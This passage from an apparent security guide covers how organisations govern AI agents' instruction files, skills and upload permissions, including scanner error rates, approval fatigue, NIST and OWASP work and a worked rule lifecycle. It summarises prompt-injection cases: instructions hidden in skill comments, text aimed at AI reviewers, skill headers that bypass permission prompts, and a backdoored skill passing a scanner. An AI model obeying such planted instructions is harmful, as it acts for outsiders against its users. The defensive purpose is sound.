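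Hidden text is the easier problem. In *When Skills Lie*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) put a malicious instruction in an HTML comment in an otherwise legitimate skill, and it influenced both models they describe, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.5-Air. A company can deal with such comments by having reviewers read the whole raw file. VirusTotal also recommends removing invisible characters and collapsing blank lines before a scanner reads the file. A review tool could also display the exact text the harness will give the model, alongside the rules already in force, because a new sentence that looks harmless alone may contradict a prohibition in another file.

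NVIDIA considers human review alone unlikely to keep pace as agents write more code, and suggests that dedicated security agents flag suspicious changes before people review them. But a reviewing agent reads text that an outsider may have written to influence it, like the comment addressed to AI summarisers in NVIDIA's test. The company can let an agent flag changes, but shouldn't treat a change as approved just because the agent didn't flag it.

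NVIDIA's other recommendations cover files that never reach a reviewer. An organisation can limit which configuration files agents may write, use endpoint security software to protect AGENTS.md from tampering, and set up alerts for unexpected changes. An alert would have revealed the file that the library wrote during NVIDIA's test, even though nobody had committed it.

### Approval fatigue

Reviewers can choose when to read a proposed rule, but requests for approval during a task interrupt other work. After many harmless requests, a person may start approving them without reading, which is known as approval fatigue.

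Trident's tests suggest that the habit could form easily. Most approval requests in them were for legitimate actions, even though every run contained an attack. Attacks should be much rarer in ordinary work, so a developer might approve requests for months without seeing a harmful one.

The damage from inattention depends on the other limits on the agent. In the same tests, a simulated user who approved everything let through far more attacks with Progent than with Trident, whose root policy no user can override. Such simulations measure the harm fatigue causes, but not how often real developers suffer from it.

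An agent may take some actions without asking for permission. HiddenLayer's *What's the Matter with Skills* describes fields in a skill's header that can bypass permission requests for tools, hide the skill from the user, or run it automatically when a condition is met. Reviewers should therefore treat a skill's header as a set of permissions.

A reviewed rule can also replace many approval requests. If 20 developers each approved five documentation uploads a day, a single rule permitting those uploads would remove 100 requests a day. But a mistake in the rule would affect every upload, so the rule deserves more review time than any single request.

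### Automated scanning and its errors

The main argument for scanning is that few companies could have people read every skill their developers try and every later update, but software can check each version. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) concludes that automated analysis is "no longer optional". It found at least one critical security issue in 13.4% of the skills it examined. At least eight skills that its researchers had manually confirmed as malicious were still on the marketplace ClawHub at publication.

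Scanners also raise many false alarms. Churchill (2026), in *A skill scanner flagged 15 of our 53 skills to delete*, ran NVIDIA's SkillSpector on a small firm's 53 skills. The scanner cleared the six skills the firm had written, but flagged 39 of the other 47 and advised against installing 15, almost all of them official plugins from vendors. Churchill used only the scanner's pattern matching, without a model, and official plugins can have real faults. Still, automatically blocking everything the scanner rejected would have removed 28% of the firm's skills, including the vendor's own guide to writing hooks.

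Scanners also miss malicious skills. PromptArmor's *Anthropic's Skill Scanner Defeated by Backdoored Skills* describes a skill that Anthropic's scanner graded "pass", even though the skill could run commands hidden in a data feed the attacker controlled. Trail of Bits got past Cisco's scanner and then submitted changes to strengthen it, so outside testing can improve these tools.

Even a fairly accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. One detector that Wang, Jiang and colleagues tested on rule files caught 79% of the altered ones and wrongly flagged 11% of the ordinary ones. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 proposed changes are malicious:

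10 × 0.79 ≈ 8 real attacks flagged

990 × 0.11 ≈ 109 harmless changes flagged

Reviewers would find one attack in about 15 alerts and might tire of those too, while two attacks would pass without an alert.

The company can reduce this burden by automatically blocking only what a program can identify with certainty, such as invisible tag characters or a file already known to be malicious. VirusTotal offers such a block in its software for agents, but administrators have to switch it on. It blocks only files whose exact hashes VirusTotal has already flagged, so changing one character of a malicious skill would avoid it. By default, the agent also keeps working if it cannot reach VirusTotal.

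Mend, a security company, argues that the industry should rely on signed provenance, pinning and inventories instead of new scanners. It says these controls belong in repositories, and it sells tools for managing repositories. The controls establish which file an organisation has and who published it, but someone still has to judge whether the file's instructions are acceptable. A scanner can help that person decide what to read first.

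### What NIST and OWASP ask for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) work on AI agent identity and authorization is at an early stage. In February 2026 it published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which does not set requirements. In the paper, NIST asks how organisations should identify, authenticate and control agents that can access company systems and act with little supervision, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. NIST proposes a demonstration with commercially available technology, which should lead to a practical guide, according to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, Galluzzo (2026) reported in November in *Advancing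 Standards for Agent Identity*.

These questions are about the agent as the party requesting access. An agent could prove its identity and hold the correct permissions while following a rule that an outsider had planted.

The concept paper's other subjects are more relevant to who writes the rules. Project Navi's response to the paper addresses the sections on prompt injection and on auditing and non-repudiation (keeping evidence that prevents someone from later denying what they did). It proposes three separate containers, one each for an untrusted agent, a broker and a privileged program that carries out actions, with a step at which a person gives informed consent. NIST's guide could extend non-repudiation to rules by having organisations record who wrote and approved each one, as well as what the agent did.

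OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026) deals more directly with where instructions come from. Version 0.5 pairs each of ten risks with measures against it:

- signing and registry scanning for malicious skills
- provenance and transparency logs for compromised suppliers
- pinning and hash verification for skills that change after approval
- inventory, audit and identity controls for a lack of governance.

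OWASP rates malicious skills as a critical risk and a lack of governance as a medium one.

The measures can establish who published a skill and whether it has changed, but not who at a particular company may permit uploads. The company would still have to write an administrative policy for that, such as W. The list is about skills, so the company would also have to extend the measures to AGENTS.md files and saved memory. OWASP classes the project as an incubator, its label for early-stage work, and following it is voluntary.

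### One upload rule from proposal to revocation

Suppose the company keeps its upload permissions in a structured file and refuses any upload that no rule permits. Its monitor can see the host and the file in each request. The maintainer wants the release agent to publish documentation on docs.example. That host is on the approved list, but no rule yet permits uploads to it. W requires two maintainers for every new permission.

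1. **Proposal.** On Monday at 10:00, the maintainer proposes rule D, which permits the release agent to upload files from the documentation folder to docs.example. The proposal includes a reason, an owner and an expiry date 90 days away.
2. **Tests.** Software checks the file for hidden characters, confirms that W covers the host, and runs a set of saved requests against the old and new rules.
3. **Review.** A second maintainer reads the raw text and checks that the company still controls docs.example. They notice that the folder also contains internal notes, so the first maintainer limits D to the `public` subfolder. The tests run again on the new text.
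4. **Signing.** Both maintainers sign the same record of version 12 of the file. The harness requires signatures from two different people.
5. **Release.** On Tuesday morning, one developer's machine receives version 12. The others receive it that afternoon, after a real upload has worked.

After the review, the tests in step 2 should give these results:

| Request | Before D | With D |
|---|---|---|
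| A page in `public` to docs.example | Deny | Permit |
| Internal notes to docs.example | Deny | Deny |
| The build to ci.example | Permit | Permit |
| A page in `public` to drop.example | Deny | Deny |

The third row shows whether the change has broken M. Prose rules are harder to test, because the same model may follow a rule in one run and not in the next. The company can run an agent repeatedly on the same task, but even after 30 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence.

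For each upload, the monitor records the agent, the developer who started it, the file, the host, the verdict, version 12 and the rule that determined the verdict. If documentation later appears in the wrong place, the security team can check whether D permitted the upload and who approved D. For prose rules, the harness can record the hash of each file it loaded. These hashes identify the text that was in the context, but not which sentence led the model to act.

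Six weeks later, the company moves its documentation elsewhere and plans to give up docs.example. The security team first removes the host from the approved list and signs the new list. Under reduction, rule D then stops applying at the next request on every machine that has the new list. The maintainer also signs version 13 of the permissions file, without D, so that the rule will not take effect again if someone restores the host.

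A machine that missed the update may still have the old list, so the company should keep control of the domain until the last signed list that included it has expired.

Developers should also restart any running agents whose context mentions docs.example, and search instruction files and saved memory for the old address. Removing the original of a rule or skill does not remove its copies. ThreatRoundup's *Fake 'Improved' Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that the security company AIR still counted 487 public repositories with one campaign's malicious files on November 26, after the attacker's original account had gone. Of these, 413 were forks, which are copies made through the hosting site. One malicious skill was still listed on skills.sh as having passed three security audits.

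If the company revokes a rule because someone has misused it, the team must also search the logs for every upload made under that rule, because revocation only prevents further uploads.

### Delay, and what a small team can leave out

Rule D took a little over a day to reach everyone, and most of that time was spent waiting for people. The release doesn't have to wait that long, because a developer can approve a single upload by hand. If the company doesn't allow this, developers will probably look for ways around the procedure, such as copying files to the server themselves.

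Withdrawing a permission should be faster than granting one. Any member of the security team could withdraw one alone, with a second person checking the decision the next day. Any member could also add an emergency prohibition, but it should expire after a day or two unless someone else confirms it, because a mistaken prohibition can stop a release.

Three developers who share one repository and watch their agents work can reasonably do much less. They could restrict network access to a short list of hosts, require a colleague's approval for changes to instruction files, and keep reviewed copies of the few skills they use. The repository's history would serve as their log. They could skip separate signatures and staged releases if they accept that a stolen account might let someone change their rules.

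A developer working alone cannot have a second person approve rule changes, but can set the harness to require confirmation before any edit to an instruction file, and can reread the changes before committing them. How strict the controls need to be depends more on what the agents can access than on the number of developers. Two people whose agent runs overnight with access to customer records need enforced rules and reliable logs more than a team of fifty does if its agents can only edit code in a sandbox.
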